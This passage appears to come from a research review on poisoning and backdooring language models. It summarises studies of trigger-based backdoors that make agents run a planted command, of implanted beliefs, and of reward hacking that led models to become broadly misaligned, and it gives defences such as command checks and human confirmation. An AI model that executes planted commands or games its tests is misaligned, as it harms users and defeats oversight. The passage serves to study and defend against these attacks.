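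Demonstrations sometimes work. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training, even though their sample chats also used the wrong format. Much less has to carry over for a model to produce nonsense after a trigger than for it to write a particular command in the middle of a task.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Tell, don't show* (2023), Meinke and Evans fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on examples in which an assistant refuses to give medical advice. The training data also stated that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts, which the examples never mentioned. When users asked about those body parts, the model mostly followed the examples and refused. The statements shifted the log-odds of giving advice by only 0.58, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.8% (the paper says 3%). In a similar experiment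 on GPT-3 models, the effect grew only from 0.31 to 0.52 between 400 million and 175 billion parameters.

The two studies can be reconciled if statements guide behaviour mainly where examples don't contradict them. Meinke and Evans deliberately made the statements and examples conflict, whereas none of the clean examples that Hu and colleagues used involved the trigger. This is much the same as the competing-text argument, applied to post-training. The studies also differed in the amount of poison. Meinke and Evans used 200 phrasings of each kind of statement in 2023, while Hu and colleagues later used hundreds of thousands of documents.

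Documents that state a rule are also harder to filter out because they contain no sample chats to look for. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by limiting the agent's permissions or asking a person to confirm risky actions. These checks don't depend on how many poisoned documents reached the corpus.

### Beliefs as carriers of behaviour

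If stated rules work because the model treats them as true, backdoors and belief shifts are less distinct than they looked. An attacker could change what a model does by changing what it treats as true. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this in fine-tuning, where models often used implanted facts in tasks that only indirectly involved them. Developers can also use this effect for good purposes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that training on documents about a model's intended behaviour, before the usual fine-tuning, substantially reduced harmful actions by agents.

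Describing the October results as belief is still an interpretation, because Hu and colleagues counted commands and didn't ask the finished agents what the trigger meant. An agent that could explain the rule in plain words would be better evidence of belief than one that could only follow it.

There is also evidence that stated beliefs have little effect when they have to override what a model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to a model's late pretraining that described reward hacking, or gaming its tests, as acceptable. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably and approved of it in their own work, but they still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Telling the model during reinforcement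 learning that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this.

Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can steer later behaviour predictably when they insert a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they try to override an existing one. A link between an arbitrary trigger and a command is a new association, while a false claim about a famous subject or a change in how an assistant regards honesty or harm has to override existing ones. The success of stated rules here is therefore little reason to expect that even the same number of documents calling AI systems dishonest would make an assistant dishonest.

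How long a planted behaviour lasts also depends on later training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied many agents that acquired backdoors in fine-tuning and were then fine-tuned further. The later training erased some backdoors, left others partly working, and didn't remove the rest. Hu and colleagues used one post-training recipe, with only 200 tasks in its reinforcement-learning stage, and no late pretraining stage on better data, which many developers now add. Their counts could therefore be too low for a commercial model. They could also be too high if vulnerability keeps rising with model size. Hu and colleagues also planted one fixed command, and leave open whether a behaviour that must adapt to each situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to every program an agent edits, would last as well.
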